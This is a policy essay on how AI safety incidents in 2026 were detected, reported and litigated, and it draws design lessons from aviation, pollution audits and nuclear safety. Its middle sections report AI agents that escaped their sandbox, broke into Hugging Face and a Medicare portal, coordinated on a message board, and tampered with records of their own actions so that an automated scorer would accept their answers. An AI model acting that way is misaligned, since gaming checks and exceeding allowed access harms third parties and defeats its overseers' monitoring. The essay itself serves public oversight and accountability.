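Only the attorney general can sue a company for breaking SB 53's safety duties. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. That is 0.01% of annual computing costs for a company that spends $10 billion a year on computing.

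SB 53 therefore gives information mainly to two state bodies, only one of which can impose penalties. Reporters and plaintiffs' lawyers get whatever the company decides to publish. People can still bring ordinary injury claims, and a published plan could help them show what the company itself considered careful. But to see an incident report, they would have to sue and get it through discovery, which is hard if the report is the only evidence that anything happened.

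An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have involved more people, requiring yearly outside audits and a way to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, and its author, state senator Scott Wiener, wrote SB 53 as a compromise. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that SB 53 also lost safety and liability provisions after the industry lobbied against it.

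Supporters describe SB 53's approach as "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report co-written by Marta Ziosi, explains that the state trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. The aim is to collect evidence now so that lawmakers can write better rules later. The report's disclosures also show how small the pool of experts is. One of its writers now works at Anthropic, another works at the state office that receives the incident reports, and Dean Ball, who advised on it, works at OpenAI. Moves like these could easily lead the company, the state and the outside experts to share the same assumptions, though they don't show that anyone is biased.

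### The July break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face announced on 16 July, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), that it had detected and stopped an intrusion by an autonomous AI system. It had told law enforcement but didn't know whose system was responsible. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial AI models, the models' safety filters rejected the material because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff turned to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and finished in hours what they said would normally take days.

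OpenAI took longer to notice. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, the main part of the attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. An internal monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July. The next day OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it told the public on 21 July.

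In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on its servers, and said that OpenAI's own security team had also discovered it. Both may be true, but the alert came at least six days after the attack peaked and three days after Hugging Face published its warning. OpenAI later accepted that some earlier signals could have led to a faster response. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May.

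Public pressure helped get more information out. According to Fortune (2026), executives at other AI companies demanded details, and on 24 July OpenAI promised a technical report. OpenAI published a 37-page account on 26 August. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, two outside research organisations that OpenAI had asked to study the incident, published 91 pages of their own.

METR and Redwood's report corrected the accepted account, given by OpenAI in July, that its models were looking for the answers to a test. The report found that the agents could already produce the answers. They spent most of their effort getting an automated scorer to accept the answers as legitimately obtained, including by tampering with the records of their own actions. About 1,200 agents had been communicating on an improvised message board, and 700 of them joined the attack.

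The review by METR and Redwood could not explain why nobody stopped the failures sooner. At OpenAI's request, they agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards worked or how it had investigated and fixed the failures. Mission Local reports that the review covered 26 June to 13 July, and METR says the roughly 1,300 transcripts it received focused on 7 to 13 July. Neither period includes May. METR thanked OpenAI for setting an "excellent precedent" by handing over the agents' raw reasoning. That access was valuable, but OpenAI chose what to give and could have refused.

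### Why nobody had to tell California

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Arnold and Llerena (2026) offer a possible explanation in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and New York and Illinois use the same list. Three of the four require actual injury or catastrophic harm, and the break-in caused neither.

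The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to elicit it, and must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, which fits the wording better because OpenAI designed its test to measure its models' hacking skills, not to elicit deception. They considered the increase in catastrophic risk the hardest condition to meet.

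Writing in July, they couldn't tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR and Redwood's evidence of tampering came 16 days after Snow's statement and makes the case for deception much stronger, but officials could still conclude that the risk of a catastrophe had not risen enough to make the incident reportable. The timing shows why the threshold works badly, since a developer has 15 days to decide whether an incident qualifies and may need an investigation of several weeks to find out.

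The report would have added little in this case anyway. OpenAI knew by 20 July that its models were responsible, so a report would have been due by 4 August. By then the company had published far more than the law requires. A duty to report matters more for incidents that a company would prefer to keep quiet, and nobody outside the companies knows how many of those there are. In September, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that oversees the law, was still quoted as saying it was unclear whether any company was complying.

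Members of Congress asked OpenAI for key records and got little. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had more success, though slowly. He opened an investigation and served a subpoena in September, which led to a lawsuit in November. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier.

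### Eighty-four days before Australia heard

On 18 June (19 June in Australia), OpenAI researchers were using an internal model to study public medical spending. The model got past restrictions on Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service and accessed public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the portal's contents as non-sensitive.

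Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, learned of the access on 11 September from an email OpenAI had sent the day before. The email came 84 days after the access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing what Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". So OpenAI took up to 55 days to learn of the access, and at least another 29 to tell anyone in Australia.

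A 15-day reporting deadline would have cut the delay only from 84 days to 70. Counting from 12 August, the report would have been due on 27 August, 14 days before the email. To remove most of the delay, OpenAI would have had to notice what its agent had done in June, and no reporting law can make a company report something it hasn't noticed.

The email then went to an inbox for public tip-offs, which attracted hoaxes and was checked once a day. Staff saw it about 36 hours later. After a weekend and some tests, they confirmed the weakness on 15 September and told the national cyber security centre. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute only heard nine days after the email arrived. Australia's deputy prime minister had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier that month, about a week before the government received formal notice, according to HeadTopics' *Australia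 to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, together with six reports, none of which covered the Medicare incident. The framework puts cases that affect other organisations on a "Slow Track", partly for security reasons. Security is a good reason to delay publishing a weakness that other attackers could use, but it doesn't explain why a company would wait four weeks to tell the organisation that has to fix it.

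| | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics portal |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | Mainly 8–13 July | 18 June |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face, by 16 July | OpenAI, by 12 August |
| When OpenAI knew its models were responsible | 20 July | By 12 August |
| When the affected organisation learned the source | About 21 July | 11 September |
| When the public learned the source | 21 July | Late September |

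Once it knew of the breach, the Australian government moved faster than the courts or the police. It ordered a rapid review in September. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that in October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of parliament and described new internal controls. OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament that they would welcome a duty to report such breaches, and acknowledged that disclosure was currently voluntary.

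Albanese announced on 10 November that his government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. Australia plans to introduce a law in 2027 with a regulator that can evaluate models independently and impose large penalties, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Albanese told reporters that the recommendations included mandatory reporting, but the official text, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), recommends only that the government "consider" it. Companies that report promptly may get some protection from penalties. This should help, because a company that expects punishment for every report has a reason not to look hard for incidents.

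The government kept the review's findings secret. Most of the detailed timeline became public on 23 November, when a minister tabled nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that Senator Fatima Payman had requested. Police never investigated because nobody had formally reported a crime.

### Incidents that came out by other routes

The list of known incidents keeps growing. Anthropic said in July that its Claude models had entered three outside organisations during tests, and Meta also disclosed a case. According to Mission Local, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the takeover of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed. SB 53 did not require the companies to report any of these cases.

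The German case is the only one of these that journalists reported before the company announced it. It shows that public scrutiny can expose such incidents even when the technology is kept inside a laboratory, because the damage appears on someone else's computer. An agent that did something dangerous entirely inside its developer's network would leave no trace on outside computers, so the published cases are a poor guide to how many incidents occur.

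### Suing under laws written for something else

Because no AI safety statute fits, states and campaign groups have turned to general laws on consumer protection, unfair business practices and public nuisance. These laws help because some don't require an injured person who can trace a loss to a particular model, a requirement that many damages claims over AI would fail to meet.

| Who sued | Whom | What they want | Harm they rely on |
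|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, June 2026, with a further request in September | OpenAI | In the September request, a bar on new models without outside oversight | For that request, mainly future harm |
| Eight states, 14 October | OpenAI | Penalties, an end to misleading safety claims and, in some cases, deletion of children's data | Mainly past conduct and injuries |
| Four non-profits, 12 November | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division | A halt to developing the most advanced models | Mainly future harm |
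| California, 16 November | OpenAI | Action against testing without adequate safeguards | A past attack and the risk of another |

The eight states are Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that OpenAI's ChatGPT has reinforced users' delusions, given dangerous medical advice and coached people to harm themselves or others. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* describes their demands. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that all but Arizona have Republican attorneys general and that the same legal approach won $942 million from Meta. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with states on industry-wide rules. Dozens of private suits came before the states' action, including wrongful-death claims by families, and the Canadian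 province of British Columbia sued in September over a shooting.

The eight state cases are closely related, so at least one win is less likely than it would be if they were independent. If each state had a 30% chance of winning and the outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one state wins would be 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%. If all eight cases depend on the same question, such as whether a general safety claim counts as misleading, that chance could be close to 30%. However, state courts can disagree with one another, which a single federal case would not allow.

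Only California's suit deals directly with the Hugging Face break-in. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without the necessary safeguards, that the attack was foreseeable and that OpenAI misled the public. He relies on public nuisance law and a ban on unfair or fraudulent business practices, not on SB 53. His office also says that OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about other incidents. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that OpenAI had earlier called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger controls and more isolated test environments.

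Economic pressure did not stop the attorney general from bringing this suit, ten months after SB 53 took effect and four months after the attack. AI companies attracted $366 billion of venture capital to California in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and helped turn the state's deficit into a surplus.

### Harm that has not happened yet

The non-profits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, have the hardest case. According to Claims Journal, they cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity and ask a San Francisco court to block further development. They face two problems that the states mostly avoid.

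The non-profits must first show that they have the right to sue. Under California's unfair competition law, private plaintiffs must have lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. The attorney general can sue without showing such a loss, and a court can then forbid the practice and add penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's highest court let an association of doctors count the staff time it had spent fighting an insurer's policy as a loss. The non-profits could try the same argument with the time they have spent responding to AI companies' conduct.

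The other problem is persuading a judge to act on a prediction. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), environmental groups wanted limits on the US Navy's sonar training, which they said would injure whales. The Supreme Court ruled that irreparable harm must be likely, not merely possible, to justify a preliminary injunction. State courts have their own tests, which are similar.

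A test like that deals poorly with a small chance of enormous harm. Suppose the evidence convinced a judge that continued development carried a 2% chance each year of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected harm would be $20 billion a year, which could justify expensive precautions. But an event with a 2% chance isn't likely in the ordinary sense, so the judge could accept all the evidence and still refuse. A regulator with the power to license models could act on the same risk.

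Florida's request for outside oversight should be easier to justify than a halt because it is more modest, but the judge would have to decide who counts as independent and what they must check. Few bodies could do the job. California can point to something that already happened and ask the court to prevent a repeat. The eight states can win by showing that statements were misleading, without proving that any future model is dangerous, but they may get only more careful advertising.

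None of these cases had reached a final judgment by early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill that would limit state AI rules, would still let states apply general laws like these. For now, the suits may matter mainly for the information they bring out. If judges let them proceed to discovery, lawyers could ask the questions that METR and Redwood agreed not to ask, including what OpenAI knew in May.

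### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI also stopped some of its own work. After the Hugging Face break-in, it deactivated the unreleased model that had led the attack. According to Axios, it announced on 18 August a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error. It also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

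OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the changes that followed. The company now runs frontier training without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

Both pauses came before the October and November lawsuits, so the dates don't support crediting those suits. Florida had sued in June, and California's investigation was under way by September, so legal pressure may have played some part. But OpenAI gave the research model's internet access as the reason for the September pause, and it had just attacked another company by accident. Press coverage, worried staff, customers and the engineers' own alarm could each have been enough to make it careful. Nobody outside OpenAI can separate these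 influences without access to the internal discussions that led to the decision.

The pauses show that a developer can stop its most advanced training for eleven days and start again. But they were voluntary, and no outside body had authority to decide whether the fixes were good enough for work to resume.

### METR's review of Anthropic

On 20 October METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning that they pursue aims their developer did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause such a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training.

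METR wrote that Anthropic's report was "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. That makes the agreement fragile. If the risk is low because the models' capabilities are limited, the conclusion stops holding as models improve, and Anthropic's methods may not detect the increase.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led it to believe that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reporter or legislator who read only the published report would therefore have overestimated the monitoring. The review worked as a check because METR could see more than the public.

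METR still depended on Anthropic, which ran the tests, kept the logs and supplied the unpublished examples. If Anthropic had overlooked a problem, METR would have had little chance of finding it from the same material. Outside reviewers in this position are good at judging whether the evidence supports the conclusion, as METR did here, but much worse at finding evidence the company has not collected. METR's work with OpenAI had a similar limit.

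### Europe's timetable

The European Union's AI Act places duties on high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, credit decisions, education and the courts. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027 (Bauer 2026, *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*). Duties for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery, moved to 2 August 2028. Bauer runs a compliance firm, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, but the dates come from the legislation.

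One of the postponed duties is human oversight, which requires that a person be able to understand a high-risk system's limits and override it. Compliance is difficult to inspect because a regulator can check that a company appointed and trained someone, but not whether that person would overrule the system. Bauer cites a trial in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from scans, and 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance came from trusting the AI too much.

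The European Commission also dropped one plan for after-harm oversight in February 2025, when it withdrew the proposed AI Liability Directive without a successor. The directive would have made civil claims over AI easier to prove. The revised Product Liability Directive remains, and member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers software and makes companies disclose evidence. It also lets a court presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The company can try to rebut the presumption.

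That addresses the step at which many AI cases would fail, which is tracing the harm to its source. But only individual people can claim under the directive, for harms such as injury, damaged property or lost data. Hugging Face and an Australian government agency therefore could not have used it, though a person hurt by a medical chatbot might be able to.

As a result, Europe's stronger liability rules take effect almost a year before most of the high-risk duties. In Shavell's terms, companies will face lawsuits without a minimum safety standard set by regulators. This gap matters most for small firms that couldn't pay for the harm they cause.

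The postponement concerns particular uses of AI. The Act deals separately with the most capable general-purpose models, and Arnold and Llerena expect the European AI Office to receive safety information from the developers of those models soon. The Act allows confidential sharing with other countries, so Europe could learn of an incident before California does and pass it on. SB 53 has no matching provision for foreign governments, so if California had received a report about the Medicare portal, the Australian government would not have been on the law's list of recipients.

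### The tally so far

In the table, "caught" means somebody found the problem by their own means in time to limit it. "Late" means they found it or acted only afterwards, and "missed" means they did neither. The lawsuits count as late even if they eventually succeed. The September case is the research model that gained internet access before OpenAI's second pause.

| Incident | Company's own monitoring | Affected organisation | Regulators | Courts | Private enforcement | Public scrutiny |
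|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German website, May | Not known | Not known | Missed | Missed | Missed | Late: Reuters reported it months afterwards |
| Medicare portal, June | Late: up to 55 days | Missed until OpenAI's email | Late: told in September, new law planned | Missed: no police investigation | Missed | Late: details came through parliament and the press |
| Hugging Face, July | Late: a week after the peak | Caught | Missed under SB 53 | Late: California sued in November | Missed: no known suit by Hugging Face | Late: outside review in August |
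| Research model's internet access, September | Caught: OpenAI paused training | None known | No known role | No known role | No known role | Late: OpenAI published its account in November |

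## Ways to keep mechanisms independent

METR could judge Anthropic's monitoring only because Anthropic shared examples that it had left out of its public report. Most outside checks similarly depend on the company's documents or fees, or on another body's verdict. Lawmakers can remove some of these dependencies by changing who does the checking, who pays for it and who receives the evidence. Support for these changes ranges from a mathematical model to a randomised experiment on 473 factories.

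### One body before the accident, another after it

For many years Canada's Department of Transport set aviation safety standards, licensed airlines and crews, and ran airports. It also investigated crashes, so an investigator who blamed a weak standard was blaming their own employer. The government eventually gave the investigations to a separate Canadian Aviation Safety Board.

*The Public Management of Risk* (Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet, 2010) gives a formal argument for splitting the work like this. In the model, a firm chooses whether to pay for precautions that make an accident less likely. The firm has too little money to pay for the damage, so the government rewards it for avoiding accidents, with either cash or gentler rules in future. An inspector may visit before any accident, and a firm caught without precautions loses the reward. If an accident happens and nobody yet knows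 whether the firm took care, an investigator may find out.

If the inspector and the investigator are both honest, it doesn't matter whether they work for the same body. The investigator is then a waste of money, because a firm that has had an accident has already lost its reward. The investigator is useful only when the inspector might take a bribe, such as a job offer or a campaign contribution.

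Suppose an inspector catches a careless firm, which would keep $40,000 on average if the inspector stayed quiet. Hiding a bribe reduces its value, and larger bribes lose a larger share, so suppose also that a bribe of *x* thousand dollars is worth only *x* − *x*²/200 thousand to the inspector. If the inspector's own office would also investigate any accident, the firm can safely promise $40,000 whether or not one happens. That bribe is worth $32,000 to the inspector, so the government has to offer that much for an honest report.

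Now suppose a different body investigates accidents, and its investigators can uncover bribes as well as missing precautions. If a careless firm has an accident half the time and the investigators reach the truth in 40% of those cases, there is a 20% chance of exposure. The inspector would lose the bribe if exposed, so the firm has no reason to pay it in that case. For the same average cost, it can promise $50,000 in the other 80% of cases. But a $50,000 bribe is worth only $37,500 to the inspector, and an 80% chance of it is worth $30,000. Keeping the inspector honest therefore costs the government $2,000 less than before. If the investigators always reached the truth, it would cost $24,000.

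In this model, the investigators never punish the firm, but they make the inspector more expensive to bribe, which makes inspections better value for money.

The result assumes that large bribes are harder to hide than small ones; otherwise, splitting the two jobs would gain nothing. It also assumes that the inspector and the investigators do not collude, and that the firm does not expect to bribe the investigators too. When Hiriart and colleagues drop that last condition, the government has to reward the investigators for honesty as well, and the split is still worthwhile if inspections succeed often enough. A second body also costs money to set up. Hiriart and colleagues expect the split to suit established industries with routine inspections, and industries where precautions are expensive. They therefore doubt that the US Department of Energy was wise to merge its safety guidance and safety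 oversight offices.

The paper does not test its model's predictions, and the model covers only corruption. Separate investigators can also correct an honest inspector's mistake, because they start from the wreckage rather than the firm's application.

### Auditors whom the company cannot choose

Private auditors often depend on the companies they check for their income. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, required heavily polluting plants to have a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The rules limited an audit firm to three years in a row with the same plant, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping some of the readings.

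Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state's regulator. They put a random half of 473 plants under a new system:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
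- In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees and the least accurate 35,000.

The colleges also measured some plants under the old system. Auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, which let plants pass without attracting attention. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors reported, probably because making up a reading just under the limit cost less than taking a real one.

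Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely passed about 29% of readings. The new system cut that by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a pass at a plant that had not hired it. The false reports therefore came largely from the way plants hired and paid auditors, and replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones would have left that cause in place.

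Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly in waste water. Yet the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made almost all of the cuts. The regulator's records suggest that these plants responded to honest audits because they faced the harshest penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% where a plant exceeded it by less than half.

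The evidence that reports became more honest is very strong. How much pollution fell is less certain, because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the drop. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11. The experiment tested the four changes together. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but that comparison was not randomised. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the costs at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, and warn that the colleges might start colluding with auditors if the system ran longer.

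The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would let AI developers choose their own verifiers, as Gujarat's plants chose their auditors. Congress could instead require developers to pay fees into a fund and have an agency assign the verifiers. Because few teams are qualified and the systems are complicated to learn, assignments would probably have to last several years, which Duflo and colleagues also suggest for financial audits.

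### Investigators with nothing to defend

Accident investigators can be independent of both the company and its regulator. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) began in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation. Congress made it fully separate in 1975 so that it could freely criticise the agencies that regulate transport. Its staff go to crash sites, take the flight recorders and can subpoena records. The board does not approve aircraft or write rules, so it loses nothing by finding that an approved design was faulty.

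In 1991 a Boeing 737 crashed near Colorado Springs, killing 25 people, and the NTSB could not determine the cause. In 1994 another crashed near Pittsburgh, killing 132. Boeing argued that a pilot had probably pressed the wrong rudder pedal. After more than four years, the board concluded that a valve had most likely jammed and turned the rudder the opposite way from the pilot's command. The FAA, which had approved the original design, later ordered airlines to fit a new rudder control system.

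The NTSB relies on engineers from Boeing and the airlines in its investigations because nobody else knows the aircraft as well. But it keeps out their lawyers and insurers and writes its own conclusions. American law bars people from using those conclusions as evidence in a damages suit. This keeps investigators out of disputes over compensation, but injured people have to prove the cause again in court.

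The board's main weakness is that it can only recommend. After the fuel tank of a Boeing 747 exploded off Long Island in 1996, killing 230 people, it urged the FAA to require changes that would make the vapour in fuel tanks less flammable. The FAA did not do so until 2008.

Unlike METR and Redwood, an equivalent body for AI could demand a developer's logs without agreeing in advance which questions to leave alone. It would also need permission to investigate near misses, so that it would not have to wait for a catastrophe.

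### Reports that go to someone else as well

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Its crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly survived. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

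Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their mistakes to NASA, which removes names and circulates the lessons. NASA has no power to punish pilots. The FAA pays for the system and generally waives penalties for accidental violations that pilots report within ten days. Pilots can therefore report a mistake to NASA without giving the FAA evidence against them.

Reports add the most independence when someone other than the company writes them. American hospitals must report a death that a medical device may have caused to both the FDA and the manufacturer, so the FDA doesn't have to wait for the manufacturer's version. Under SB 53, by contrast, the developer sends its account to one state office. Sending a copy to a second office would help if the first ignored or lost it, but both would be relying on the same description of what happened.

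### Searching for shared failures

Nuclear engineers look for common causes of failure before an accident reveals them. They list the parts that back one another up and what those parts share, from cooling water to maintenance crews. They also walk through the plant, because two cables that look separate on a drawing may run through the same tray. For each shared feature, they ask what event could disable everything that depends on it. Then they remove the shared dependence or estimate how often it will cause failures. Some remedies are cheap, such as having different crews service the backup pumps on different days.

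The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania shows why maintenance is on the list. All three emergency feedwater pumps started as designed, but the valves on both of their supply lines were shut. They had apparently been left that way after a test two days earlier, so one routine task had made all three pumps useless. The operators took eight minutes to notice, though this delay did not cause the partial meltdown by itself.

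The same review works on institutions if it starts from one particular danger. Take an AI agent that tampers with records inside its developer's own network:

| Body | Who first tells it | Where its evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| State safety office | The developer | The developer's report |
| Outside reviewers | The developer | Logs the developer selects |
| Court | Nobody, since no outsider is hurt | The developer's files, if a case ever starts |
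| Reporter | An employee of the developer | Whatever the employee can copy |

Reading down each column shows the shared cause. A second state office would add another row with the same entries. The company that rents the developer its computers might add a different entry if the law required it to keep its own access records and report suspicious ones.

Institutions can also test safeguards by planting problems for them to catch, as airport security does. In 2015 undercover investigators got fake weapons and explosives past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. To test whether two safeguards fail together, officials could plant the same 40 problems in the material that a regulator and an auditor each review. Suppose each misses eight. If they failed independently, they would both miss about 1.6 of the 40 on average. If they both miss the same six, something links them, because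 chance alone would produce that much overlap only about once in 5,400 exercises. An exercise this small can expose a strong shared weakness, but it cannot prove that joint failures are rare.

The participants must not know which cases are planted, or they will be more alert than usual. Nobody can plant fake lawsuits in a court, but retired judges could work through the evidence from closed cases instead.

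### The case for one strong regulator

Keeping safeguards independent usually means adding oversight bodies, and each added body can stop safe products as well as dangerous ones. If four bodies each wrongly reject 5% of safe medicines, and a medicine needs approval from all four, together they keep 18.5% of safe medicines from patients, assuming their mistakes are independent.

Splitting oversight can also spread expertise too thinly. If a country has eight engineers who understand a new reactor, and a proper review takes six, dividing them evenly between two agencies leaves neither with enough. Two agencies may also demand incompatible changes, and each can blame the other after a disaster. People may also work less hard when they expect someone else to catch the problem, a possibility raised in both Ting's model and Sagan's objections to extra guards.

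Companies can also exploit a choice of regulators. In 2007 the American mortgage lender Countrywide switched to the Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal regulator with a reputation for being less strict. The office depended on fees from the firms it supervised. Congress abolished it in 2010, after several of its largest firms had collapsed.

The existence of several bodies doesn't show that anyone judged them useful. Blanken and Lepore (2012), in *Unpacking the Various Meanings of Redundancy*, point out that military duplication often comes from services that want bigger budgets and politicians who want jobs for their districts. In the 1950s the US Air Force and Army each developed a medium-range missile, and one general called the pair "about as alike as the Ford and the Chevrolet". Blanken and Lepore do defend using different methods for one vital task, as the US does by carrying nuclear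 weapons on bombers, submarines and land-based missiles.

The merging of American intelligence after the attacks of September 2001 offers evidence for both sides. The CIA knew by March 2000 that one future hijacker had flown to Los Angeles and that another held an American visa, but it did not ask for them to be added to the government's watch list until August 2001. The 9/11 Commission argued in its report that the government should integrate its sources "to see the enemy as a whole", and complained that duplicate analysis put extra demands on overstretched collectors such as the National Security Agency. Congress had already combined 22 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security, and in 2004 it created a director of national intelligence.

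*The Architecture of Smart Intelligence* (O'Connell, 2006) describes a trade-off between unifying agencies and keeping some redundancy. Unification can lose dissenting views, as the intelligence on Iraq shows. In October 2002 most American agencies believed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, and cited its purchases of aluminium tubes. The Energy Department, which had the government's centrifuge experts, thought the tubes were probably for something else. The State Department's intelligence bureau doubted the whole conclusion. Both were right about the tubes, and a single merged service might never have put either view in writing. But the dissent did not stop the war, because a separate opinion also needed someone willing to act on it.

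About a decade after the attacks, Eurasia Review's *Intelligence Gathering And Reform* judged the FBI's shift towards prevention and the National Counterterrorism Center fairly successful, and the Department of Homeland Security and the new director much less successful. This is one commentator's judgment, and nobody can count the attacks that a different structure would have prevented. The center combines information from many agencies without abolishing them. The Hoover Institution called Congress the least reformed part of the system. The 9/11 Commission counted 88 committees and subcommittees that the merged department's leaders answered to.

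Ball (2025) makes a version of this argument for AI policy in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. He thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly, and proposes letting private certifiers compete so that different methods are tried. He includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, which Countrywide's move shows are necessary. However, if each developer uses only one certifier, the industry gets a variety of methods but no model gets a second check.

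The objections about vetoes and conflicting orders apply to bodies that can stop a product, and much less to bodies that only investigate dangers and publish their findings. A government can therefore have several investigators and one regulator that decides, as American aviation does with the NTSB and the FAA. Companies then take orders from one place, and everyone knows who is responsible. But the regulator may ignore a sound finding, as the FAA did when it kept the 737 MAX flying after its own analysis forecast more crashes. Another body therefore needs the power to overrule a refusal to act. American courts generally presume that they lack that power, so Congress would have to write it into the statute that creates the regulator.
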